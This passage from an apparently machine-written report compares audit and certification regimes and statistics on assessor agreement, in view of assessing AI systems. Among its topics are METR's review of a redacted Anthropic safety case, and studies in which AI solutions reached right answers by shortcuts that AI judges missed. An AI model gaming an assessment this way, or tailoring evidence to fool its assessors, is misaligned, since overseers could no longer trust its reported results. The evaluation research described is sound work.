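The disagreement also concerned wording. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been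 accurate, but readers would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. Only someone with both versions could notice the difference, so assessors should compare them as a standard step whenever a company publishes a shortened safety case.

### What redaction leaves for the reader

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

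Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a good description of how to accelerate AI research is valuable to anyone trying to do it. But a company with embarrassing figures could give the same reason, and readers can't tell the difference. They can check that METR's reasoning fits the evidence it could publish, but they can't look for defeaters in the unpublished evidence, trace that evidence to its source, or judge whether the redactions were necessary.

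Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, objects to this kind of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity before the assessment came out. She accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants those scientists to be able to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are good.

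Cotra doubts that safety cases are the right focus for now, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish what they find. Her criticism is fair for broad claims such as "risk is low", but it applies less to narrower claims within the same argument. For example, an assessor can check the logs to see whether a filter was switched on.

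Some gaps in METR's work did not come from redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, and readers know this only because METR disclosed it.

If the evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether another team would reach the same conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests a more forceful option, that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

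## How findings become a verdict

METR was writing a review, so it could accept one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the argument for it. A certification scheme has to turn mixed findings into a single result, and existing regimes do this in very different ways.

### Common Criteria: every verdict must pass

Under Common Criteria, a product passes only if every verdict on it is a pass. Evaluators judge small units of the standard, and a fail on one unit also fails the component and class that contain it, and then the whole product. A verdict that is still inconclusive also prevents an overall pass.

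Developers can fix problems during the evaluation, which makes this less harsh. An evaluator who fails something must write an observation report that describes the problem and its severity, names who has to resolve it, and recommends a timetable. A certified product has no open failures, but it may have had many that were fixed during the evaluation.

The all-must-pass rule also magnifies the effect of small errors by assessors, much as the zero-failure rule magnifies the effect of bad luck in sampling. If an assessor checks a flawless product against 60 requirements and has a 1% chance of wrongly failing it on each, the product has about a 45% chance of failing overall. Two such assessors, if their errors are independent, would agree on 98% of the individual requirements but reach opposite overall results about half the time. Observation reports reduce this problem because a developer with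 a flawless product will contest a mistaken failure.

### ISO/IEC 17021-1: major and minor

Certifiers can certify a management system despite some failures, because the client has to fix only major nonconformities first. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. The standard sets no limit on the number of minor nonconformities.

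Auditors have to use judgement in two cases. A nonconformity can be major if there is "significant doubt" that the client controls its processes effectively, but the standard doesn't define how much doubt is significant. Several minor nonconformities on the same issue can also add up to a major one, and the standard doesn't specify how many.

Suppose customers of the recruitment firm did use release 14, the one in the auditor's sample of eight that had no bias test record. One auditor might call this a minor nonconformity because the other seven records are in order. Another might call it major because nothing stopped an apparently untested release from reaching customers. Neither auditor has broken a rule, but the firm has to wait for its certificate only if the nonconformity is major. The scheme could settle the question in advance by classifying any release that reaches customers without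 the test as a major nonconformity.

### Medical devices: a grade from 1 to 5

Regulators of medical devices wanted more detail than "major" and "minor". The Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a group of regulators and manufacturers, published a grading method in *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012). Auditors use it in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit of a manufacturer serves the regulators of the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan. The regulators' forum that succeeded the GHTF counts 31,426 audits under the program between January 2018 and May 2025 (IMDRF, 2026).

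IMDRF still lists the 2012 document as final on its *GHTF Study Group 3* page, but MDSAP auditors apply an adapted version. FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) updates the method for the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the quality standard for device makers. MDSAP revised its general audit instructions in February 2026, according to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026). The 2021 version is probably still current, because its grading rules match those that Chen (2026) describes under the new instructions in *MDSAP in 2026*.

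It works like this:

1. Start with 3 if the nonconformity falls under a clause with a direct influence on the device's safety or performance, such as design or purchasing. Start with 1 if the influence is indirect, as with training or management reviews.
2. Add 1 if an audit in the previous three years found a nonconformity under the same sub-clause.
3. Add 1 if the company has neither documented a procedure that it needs nor done what the procedure should require.
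4. Add 1 if a nonconforming device reached the market as a result.
5. Record a total of 6 as 5.

In symbols,

grade = min(5, impact + repeat + absence + release).

Suppose an auditor visits a company that sells AI software for reading chest X-rays and finds two problems.

| Finding | Impact | Repeat | Absence | Release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who label X-rays have no record of the training that the company's procedure requires. Last year's audit found a similar gap. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
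| The company replaced the model and sold the new version without validating it. Its validation procedure doesn't mention model updates. | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The first grade is hard to dispute, but the second depends on how the auditor reads two of the rules. In one of GHTF's examples, a company ships a product to five customers without evidence of design validation, and the release point applies. But an auditor who wants proof that the new model misreads X-rays could leave the point out and give a 3. *Workshop* (Winter, 2018), a set of slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists this confusion between a demonstrated and a suspected release among the places where grading was inconsistent.

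The absence point also depends on how the auditor defines the topic. Under the 2021 rules, auditors add the point if a procedure "entirely fails to address the topic", but not if it covers the topic incompletely. The company's procedure partly covers validation but doesn't mention validation of model updates, so the grade stays at 4 if the topic is validation and rises to 5 if the topic is validation of model updates. Three auditors who agree on all the facts could therefore give a 3, a 4 and a 5.

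FDA's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) requires the auditing organisation to alert the regulators within five working days if it finds one grade 5 nonconformity or more than two of grade 4. It then has 45 days instead of 90 to send them the full report. For the policy's first three months, in 2014, the text mistakenly set the grade 4 threshold at two or more.

How auditors group their findings also matters, because three separate grade 4s trigger the alert but would not if combined into one nonconformity. Auditors should combine several instances of the same failure unless the instances concern different aspects of a clause.

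The grade depends mostly on which clause was breached, not on the harm the breach could cause. A missing storage temperature record and an unvalidated heart monitor both start at grade 3. The rule on repeat findings is ambiguous. The 2021 text counts any audit within three years, but its explanation refers to the last two audits that covered the sub-clause, which can be different audits.

Even so, the method has an advantage over grading findings as "major" or "minor", because when two auditors disagree, a reader can see which of the four numbers they disagree about. MDSAP also doesn't combine the grades into a total, so many trivial findings can't outweigh a dangerous one. Each regulator gets the list and decides what to do with it.

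### CMMC: points and a second chance

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers US defence contractors that hold sensitive government information. Its Level 2 has 110 requirements, taken from NIST's SP 800-171. The assessor marks each one as met, not met or not applicable. A requirement usually has several parts, and if the contractor fails one part, the assessor marks the whole requirement "not met".

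eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of the US federal regulations, turns these marks into a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it fails, depending on how much damage the failure could do:

score = 110 − (sum of the weights of all failed requirements).

The weights add up to more than 110, so a score can be as low as −203.

A contractor that meets everything gets final status. One that doesn't may get *conditional* status if it writes a plan for correcting each failure, but only if it satisfies these conditions:

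- The score is at least 88, or 80% of 110.
- Every failure is worth one point. As The Net Effect's *Understanding POAMs in CMMC 2.0* explains, there is an exception for encryption that is in use but lacks federal validation, which costs three points.
- The failures do not include certain one-point requirements, which cover connections to outside systems, information on public websites, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and control of keys and other access devices.
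- The contractor has a system security plan, the document that describes how it implements each requirement. TrustedSec, a consultancy, calls this the most important requirement in CMMC.

The conditions interact in ways that the 80% figure hides:

| Failures | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point requirements that can wait | 88 | Conditional status |
| 23 one-point requirements that can wait | 87 | No status |
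| Unvalidated encryption and 19 one-point requirements that can wait | 88 | Conditional status |
| One five-point requirement | 105 | No status |

The last contractor meets 109 of the 110 requirements and gets nothing, while the first fails 22 and can win contracts. This is defensible if the weights are right, since one serious failure can matter more than 22 minor ones. But then the score only limits how many minor failures a contractor may have, and buyers shouldn't use it to compare contractors that have serious ones.

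Level 3, for the most sensitive work, also has an 80% minimum and its own list of failures that cannot be left for later. The list includes the lack of a security operations centre or an incident response team, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the rule.

Conditional status lasts at most 180 days, and the Pentagon can award a contract based on it (Federal Register, 2025). Within that time, the contractor must pass a closeout assessment, which covers only the requirements it failed. Otherwise, the status expires and the contractor needs a completely new assessment, according to the study site Ancitus.

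A closeout for a retrained AI model should rerun all the behavioural tests, including those it passed last time. If a developer retrains a model to stop it from leaking customer data, the retraining may also change how often the model invents facts. Reassessing only the failures takes less work and probably works for door locks, but it would be riskier for an AI model.

Few contractors will need an outside assessor for now. In July, the Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity programme after government research suggested that the phase would drive many businesses out of defence work (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). Phase 2 would have required many contractors to get third-party assessments from 10 November, but self-assessments remain in force (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). By September, the Pentagon had more than 1,100 responses to its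 request for comments, and over half of the respondents supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In October, its task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

### Online platforms: positive, positive with comments, negative

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how the auditors reach their conclusions. For each legal obligation, the auditor chooses one of three:

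- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks that the platform used, or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

For each conclusion, the auditor needs *reasonable assurance*, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The overall opinion matches the worst conclusion, so one negative conclusion makes it negative even if all the others are positive.

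As a result, the overall opinion doesn't distinguish a platform that published a transparency report late from one that failed to protect children. Readers have to read the separate conclusions to tell them apart. Those conclusions are public, unlike the findings behind most ISO certificates.

The first reports, published in late 2024, showed how much depends on definitions. The Act uses terms such as "reasonable, proportionate and effective" without setting numerical thresholds, so auditors often relied on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks. This is a common weakness in audits of an organisation's own claims, although an auditor can object to a benchmark by giving a "positive with comments" opinion.

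Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. The Act gave them a legal basis for this, since it lets auditors explain why they could not audit something. An audit firm understandably doesn't want to contradict the regulator a few months later, but readers got no independent conclusion on some of the obligations where they had most reason to want one.

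### Gaps, substitutes and late fixes

The regimes differ most in how they treat companies that lack a record, solve a problem in an unusual way, or correct a problem after the assessor has noticed it.

| Regime | Missing evidence | Compensating measure | Late correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Verdict stays inconclusive, so no overall pass | A strong result elsewhere cannot offset a fail | Possible during the evaluation, before the final verdict |
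| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Nonconformity if the standard requires the record; otherwise the auditor judges | Depends on the standard; ISO/IEC 42001 lets clients justify leaving out controls | Major: certifier verifies it before certification. Minor: a plan is enough |
| MDSAP | Graded like other failures | A technical justification for releasing a faulty device can remove the release point | Does not change the grade |
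| CMMC | Not met | Counts as met if the Pentagon has accepted it as equally effective | Ten business days for more evidence, then 180 days for failures that can wait |
| Digital Services Act | Auditor explains what it could not audit | Auditor judges whether it satisfies the obligation | Platform reports its measures within a month; the opinion stands |

CMMC's treatment of missing evidence is the hardest to exploit, because a contractor gains nothing by losing a record. Common Criteria is almost as hard to exploit, because an inconclusive verdict also blocks the certificate. The Digital Services Act is easier to exploit, because a platform may prefer that the auditor explain why it could not examine something rather than reach a negative conclusion. The auditor can reduce this problem by stating whether the platform caused the gap in evidence.

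When a contractor uses a compensating measure in place of a CMMC requirement, the Pentagon decides whether the substitute is good enough. The assessor only checks that the Pentagon has approved it and that the contractor has implemented it, so two assessors should reach the same finding. But central decisions are slow, which could be a problem for AI developers, whose safeguards change every few months. A scheme owner could publish each substitute it accepts so that later assessors can apply the same decision to other companies.

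MDSAP handles late corrections best because it records the auditor's finding in the grade and the manufacturer's response in a separate entry. A manufacturer can change a grade only by appealing, for example because the auditor got the facts wrong. If a correction erased the finding, a manufacturer that fixed the same fault before every certificate would look as good as one that never had it, and auditors could not count the fault as a repeat.

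AI schemes should probably copy this. Suppose the retailer's staff took seven minutes to stop the refund agent in the unannounced drill, when the limit was five, and took three minutes a month later. Adding one line to the certificate, "Failed in March, passed in April", would give a buyer more information than recording only the pass.

### How long a result lasts

A result describes the past, so every scheme has to decide how long people may rely on it.

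| Result | Normal life |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria certificate | Usually five years, for the evaluated version only |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Three years, with yearly surveillance |
| CMMC final Level 2 | Three years, with a yearly statement that the contractor still complies |
| CMMC conditional Level 2 | 180 days |
| Digital Services Act opinion | The audited period, with a new audit at least once a year |

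These periods suit organisations and hardware better than AI models. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are closer to the pace at which models change, but a developer can still replace a model the day after a test. A scheme therefore also needs **change triggers**, which end or suspend a result when a specified event occurs.

Under *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* (CMMC), a subpart of the US defence procurement rules, a conditional status stays current only if the contractor's compliance has not changed since it received the status. Contractors also need a new assessment after major changes to their network's architecture or boundary, but not after ordinary changes inside the boundary. This distinction would work poorly for an AI company, which can replace its model without changing its network.

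Medical regulators let manufacturers agree on some changes with them in advance. A *predetermined change control plan* describes which updates an AI device may receive and how the manufacturer will test them. According to Chen, MDSAP auditors now check that updates stayed within the approved plan and that the manufacturer did the tests. Such a plan works for predictable updates, such as retraining a model on images from a new scanner. It is less useful when a supplier replaces a general-purpose model and nobody can list the differences in advance.

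Retesting only the affected parts, as AIUC prefers, is easier if the scheme records what each verdict depends on. For example, if the retailer replaces its refund agent's model but changes nothing else, the verdicts on two of the five statements stand because the $500 limit is still in force and the payment service still enforces it. The check of last year's approvals also stands because it concerns last year. The drill probably stands, since it tested the staff and the payment service. But reviewers may now be reading summaries written by a more persuasive model, so the assessor should repeat the test with 40 requests. If the new version can also issue vouchers, the assessor must repeat the test of the limit too.

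### Automatic rechecking in FedRAMP 20x

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has already tried an alternative. Its newer route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with repeated automated checks.

The provider shows that it meets a set of *key security indicators*, such as requiring users to log in with more than a password. The pilot's rules required providers to recheck anything a machine can read at least every seven days for low-impact services and every three days for moderate-impact ones, and everything else, such as written procedures, at least every three months.

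As a result, the assessor now examines whether the automated checks measure what they are supposed to and whether the provider could switch them off unnoticed, rather than collecting screenshots. A bad check is a bigger problem than a bad sample used to be, because it gives the same wrong answer every three days and the accumulated results look like a large amount of evidence.

This method would suit parts of an AI audit. Every night, a program could request a $500.01 refund from a test copy of the refund agent and confirm that the payment service holds it. Tests of the reviewers are harder to automate, since the reviewers would soon recognise a nightly test.

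Frequent checks also need a rule for combining their results. Suppose a service has 60 checks that run every three days, and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 runs. That makes about 7,300 runs and seven false alarms a year. If one failed check cancelled the certificate, even a perfectly secure service would lose it each time. If the provider could rerun a check until it passed, the reruns would hide real failures too. A workable rule might give the provider a day to show that the alarm was false or fix the fault, suspend the verdict if the provider does neither, and keep every failed run in a log that the assessor can read.

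## How often assessors agree

The rules for combining verdicts do not test whether the verdicts are reliable. If a second assessor would have judged many of the requirements differently, the final result depends on who did the audit. The people running a scheme can check for this by having two assessors judge the same evidence separately and comparing their verdicts.

### Why 90% agreement can be weak

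Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 requirements. They agree on 90% of them, including 85 that both pass and 5 that both fail. On the other 10, each assessor fails 5 that the other passes.

But each of them passes 90 requirements out of 100, so they would often agree even if they handed out their passes and fails at random. Both would pass a given requirement with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone produces 82% agreement. **Cohen's kappa** measures how far the assessors got beyond that:

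κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A company being audited would notice the low kappa mainly in its failed requirements. Each assessor failed ten requirements, but they agreed on only five of them, so when one assessor fails a requirement, there is an even chance that the other would have passed it.

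The same 90% agreement can produce very different kappas:

| Both pass | Both fail | Split evenly | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 |

A scheme in which nearly everyone passes will therefore tend to have a low kappa, even if its assessors are careful. Such a scheme should also publish the counts, so that readers can see whether the assessors disagree often or just have few fails to agree on.

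There is no natural threshold for a good kappa. Landis and Koch's popular scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but they conceded that the scale was arbitrary. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, compared assessments with each other instead. By that comparison, a kappa of 0.44 is "poor" because about three quarters of the assessments had a higher one. But having a higher kappa than most other assessments doesn't show that the agreement is good enough to award a contract on.

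Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. This works for pass and fail, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 matters less than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* therefore counts large gaps more heavily. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. **Krippendorff's alpha** can also take the size of the gap into account, and it works for any number of assessors, even if each has judged only some of the cases:

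α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

None of these statistics can detect an error that the assessors share. Two assessors who both accept a written policy as proof of bias testing can reach a kappa of 1 and still pass companies that do no bias testing.

### Software assessments in the 1990s

Some of the most careful measurements of how often assessors agree come from the SPICE trials, an international effort to test a draft standard for assessing how well organisations develop software. Assessors rated each practice on a four-point scale, from "not adequate" to "fully adequate".

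In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith studied one assessment at a British aircraft company in 1996. An employee of the company and an outsider assessed each process together. They shared the questions in the interviews, took their own notes and wrote down their ratings before discussing them. Their agreement fell below the researchers' minimum for six of the 15 processes. For three of those, the cause was systematic bias in one assessor's ratings.

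El Emam later pooled four such studies, covering 70 assessed processes from 19 projects in seven organisations. The median kappa was 0.62, and the middle half of the values ranged from 0.44 to 0.78. These figures leave out four cases in which kappa couldn't be calculated because both assessors gave the same rating throughout, and one in which an assessor was extremely biased.

Assessors in two separate audits would probably agree less than those in the SPICE studies. Both SPICE assessors heard the same answers and saw the same documents, so the studies measured only how differently people rate identical evidence. Repeating the interviews would have cost more, and the staff might have learned the right answers the first time. In separate audits, assessors ask their own questions and draw their own samples, so they can reach different verdicts even when both apply the rule correctly.

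### Legal experts and the AI Act

Assessors of AI systems often have to compare a developer's documents with broadly worded law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people do this, using 120 excerpts of technical documentation that a language model wrote for fictional AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt addresses one of five articles of the EU AI Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

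Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, all specialising in regulation, attended a training session on the Act. Three of them then scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate but too low for strong conclusions.

Two of the experts account for much of the disagreement. One had an average bias of −0.917 points and the other +0.600, so their scores for the same excerpt would probably differ by about 1.5 points. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. This is fairly good news for scheme owners, who can measure and address an assessor's general strictness.

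The remaining disagreement is harder to fix. In the worst case, the experts scored a credit-scoring system's risk management 1, 5 and 5. They had all read the same excerpt, so either they interpreted the article differently or one of them noticed something the others missed. Most of the study's analyses use the median score, which is 5 here and hides the disagreement. Asking the experts which cases were hard didn't help much either, because they rarely marked any.

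The experts may also have made some of the same errors. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach, but 43% of the experts' scores were 4 or 5. The language model may have left some of the planned breaches out of the text, or the experts may have missed them.

For now, a verdict that documentation complies with an article of the Act is closer to one lawyer's opinion than to a measurement. When Marino and colleagues collected the scores in 2025, there were no court rulings or harmonised standards to narrow how the articles could be interpreted, and most of the standards are still missing. Since the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, a provider that consults three lawyers could rely on the one who gives its documentation a 5.

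Unlike these experts, real assessors can question the developer. A good question might have settled the credit-scoring case quickly. But two assessors may ask different questions, so access to the developer could also add disagreement.

### Two reviews of 32 companies in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement.

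DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also report 17 potential violations among 32 companies, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

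The published counts aren't enough to calculate a kappa because the 17 are problems, not companies. The two reviews disagreed about at least half of the 32 companies if each problem was at a different company, but about far fewer if the problems were concentrated at a few companies.

It also isn't clear who was right, because the state found only potential violations and the city sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers services for such audits, the city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly, but declined to fully investigate all the potential violations.

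DLA Piper reports that the department didn't use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews or consult technical experts in another city office, though it could have done both. This shows that a scheme owner can't assume its assessors use the rules it has written, and should check the files. It also means the comparison doesn't show whether two people who follow the workbook would agree.

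### What changes an auditor's findings

When assessors collect their own evidence, the result also depends on who is on the team. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which one large audit firm checked working conditions at nearly 6,000 factories. They compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for other differences, such as the number of earlier audits. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

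| Audit team | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| Includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Best-trained member has taken one more in-house course in audit skills | 0.14 more |
| Women only, compared with men only | 0.35 more |
| Mixed, compared with men only | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Most experienced member has more years in the job | More, but with diminishing gains |
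| Has more graduate education | No significant difference |

Each effect is small, but they can add up. If they combine as the statistical model assumes, a men-only team with a returning auditor and seven fewer courses would report about a fifth fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers at the same factory. The number of violations reported also depended on who paid for the audit.

The study is observational, so the firm could have sent its stricter auditors to worse factories. That seems unlikely to explain much, because the firm assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many violations each factory had. The teams that reported more may have been more thorough, or they may have written up trivial matters that others sensibly ignored.

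The finding about returning auditors is a problem for certification schemes that send the same person back every year. That person saves time by already knowing the client's systems, but may keep looking in the same places. Short and colleagues suggest that familiarity narrows what auditors notice and makes them more sympathetic to management.

### AI systems as assessors

A language model could make a second opinion much cheaper. Marino and colleagues gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 the same excerpts as their legal experts and compared each model's scores with the experts' median. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 and scores within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The lowest kappa was 0.624, for o3 mini. Newer models may well do better.

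The best figure doesn't show that the model is a better assessor than the experts, even though it is higher than their own alpha of 0.651. The two statistics are different, and the median of three experts is steadier than any one expert's score. If the experts shared a mistake, a model would have to make the same mistake to get full marks.

Some of the models were too lenient. Scores from o3 mini were above the experts' median on 54.2% of the excerpts and below it on only 1.7%. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, its bias fell but its agreement with the experts on the other measures got worse. It had apparently become stricter without getting better at finding the real problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly too strict, so a scheme has to measure each model's bias rather than assume that AI assessors are lenient.

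In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two people classify why AI agents had failed in 200 test runs. They agreed with a kappa of 0.66. An AI judge, calibrated for the task, reached only 0.51 against the reference labels. The researchers then used the judge on 6,028 runs, but grouped six kinds of failure with kappas below 0.5 as "others". An audit scheme could similarly use AI only for requirements on which it agrees well with experts.

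Shi and colleagues also used an AI auditor to screen out badly designed test tasks. It cut 1,311 difficult tasks to 307, and human reviewers applying the same criteria then kept just over 110 of those. The AI evidently passed many tasks it should have rejected. It may also have rejected good ones, but the reviewers checked only the tasks it passed. An assessor who uses AI to sort evidence should therefore also check a random sample of what it rejects.

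An assessor has to notice when a report reaches a correct conclusion by a method that doesn't support it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) tested a related skill using AI solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some solutions skipped the required derivation and guessed the answer, or found it by trial and error. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size and tried nearby numbers until it found the right six, without using the number theory the problem was meant to test.

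Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions as valid or not, and a panel of AI judges assessed them separately. The panel agreed with the experts on about 75% of the solutions but missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified, including more than half of those in chemistry. The published rates imply a kappa of about 0.45. Some disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, since only one expert labelled each solution.

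The same weakness would matter in an audit. Suppose the recruitment firm reports that its software treats men and women equally, and this happens to be true, but the firm tested only applicants it had already shortlisted. An AI assessor that gives credit for a correct conclusion and a neat table might accept the test, and would then accept it again next year when the conclusion is false. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documents to get good scores from AI assessors.

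A model with fixed settings can look reliable because it gives the same answer many times. In *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, Kong and Cao (2026) tested two small models as auditors of repetitive elements on websites. Both produced recurring outputs, but neither passed the validity checks. One mostly copied parts of its input instead of returning an assessment. The models were small and the task was unusual, so their failure rate is weak evidence about stronger models, but the checks are useful.

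Kong and Cao made web pages with known low, medium and high amounts of repetition. A model's scores counted only if it ranked the pages correctly, cited things that were on the page and gave stable answers. It also had to avoid giving the same answer for too many pages, because a model that passes every page would have perfectly stable answers. Failed outputs stayed in the calculation, so nobody could improve the results by rerunning them.

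An audit scheme could test an AI assessor in the same way, using files with known faults, and should repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. If several certifiers use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct, because they could all miss the same fault and wrongly pass the system.

### What could bring verdicts closer together

Scheme owners can try to reduce disagreement by writing clearer rules, training assessors on shared cases, having two people assess the same evidence, bringing in an adjudicator, or publishing interpretations. The studies above did not compare these remedies with each other, so the evidence for each is indirect.

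Clearer rules address the cause of disagreement most directly. The two assessors in the test by Huang and colleagues, for instance, disagreed mostly where a project described a practice in prose but had no dedicated artefact to prove it. A simpler scale seems to do little. If assessors can't tell where "largely achieved" begins, they will have the same trouble when that rating is called "pass". *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) found high agreement on a later draft of the software process standard, and merging its four ratings into three or two did not substantially improve agreement.

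A scheme owner who calculates agreement for each requirement can rewrite only those with low agreement. For example, *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (1997) reports generally high agreement, but low agreement on one practice.

The evidence on whether training makes assessors agree more is mixed. Factory auditors who had taken more courses in audit skills reported more violations, which may mean they found more but doesn't show that they agreed more. Two of the experts in Marino and colleagues' study had opposite biases, even though the experts had attended the same training session. At the aircraft company, the internal assessors had just completed a five-day course.

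Judging the same cases can show assessors how strict they are compared with their colleagues, which a course doesn't do. The scheme could give every assessor the same 30 files, including some with planted faults, and collect the verdicts before anyone discusses them. Comparing the verdicts shows which assessors are unusually strict or lenient. Checking them against the planted faults also shows the errors assessors share, which an agreement statistic can't detect. The next round needs new files because the assessors will remember the old ones.

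Double assessment has a more predictable benefit. In the example with 100 requirements, it identifies the ten on which the assessors disagree. A single assessor would have got five of those wrong on average. If an adjudicator then decides nine of the ten correctly, only one of those errors remains, along with any errors the assessors share on the other 90. Ren and colleagues found a modest gain from a similar approach with AI judges. A panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, compared with 71.6% for a single judge.

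Assessing everything twice roughly doubles the cost. A scheme could instead pick 100 verdicts at random from a year's audits and have a second assessor repeat them blind. If ten of the repeat verdicts differ from the originals, the disagreement rate for the whole scheme is probably between about 5% and 18%. That estimate is precise enough to detect a serious problem, but not to rank individual assessors.

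In the SPICE trials, the two assessors settled their differences by talking until they agreed on a joint rating. This is quick, but the more senior or more stubborn person may win. A majority vote can ignore a lone dissenter instead. In the credit-scoring case, it would have overruled the single 1 without anyone asking what that expert had seen. It is probably better for an adjudicator to read both assessors' written reasons and then decide. The file should keep the two original verdicts so that the scheme can calculate its agreement rate later.

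Unless a scheme publishes its adjudicators' decisions, later assessors may repeat arguments that have already been settled. Marino and colleagues suspect that a lack of guidelines and court rulings made their experts disagree more. Once the harmonised standards exist, a small study could test this by giving the same 120 excerpts to two new groups of experts, only one of which has the standards, and comparing the groups' alphas.

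The scheme should check each new interpretation against cases with known faults before publishing it, even if alpha rises, because a wrong interpretation would also raise alpha if assessors applied it consistently.

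## Who qualifies, pays and checks the assessor

Clearer rules and second opinions help assessors who want to reach the right verdict, but they help much less when an assessor would lose the client by reaching it.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the legal limit for dust in a factory's boiler smoke is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. This is a very good acceptance rule, because auditors measure the dust by a standard procedure and nobody has to interpret the result. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of dust readings were within the limit. But when other engineers measured the same chimneys soon afterwards, 59% of their readings were above it.

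### The Gujarat experiment

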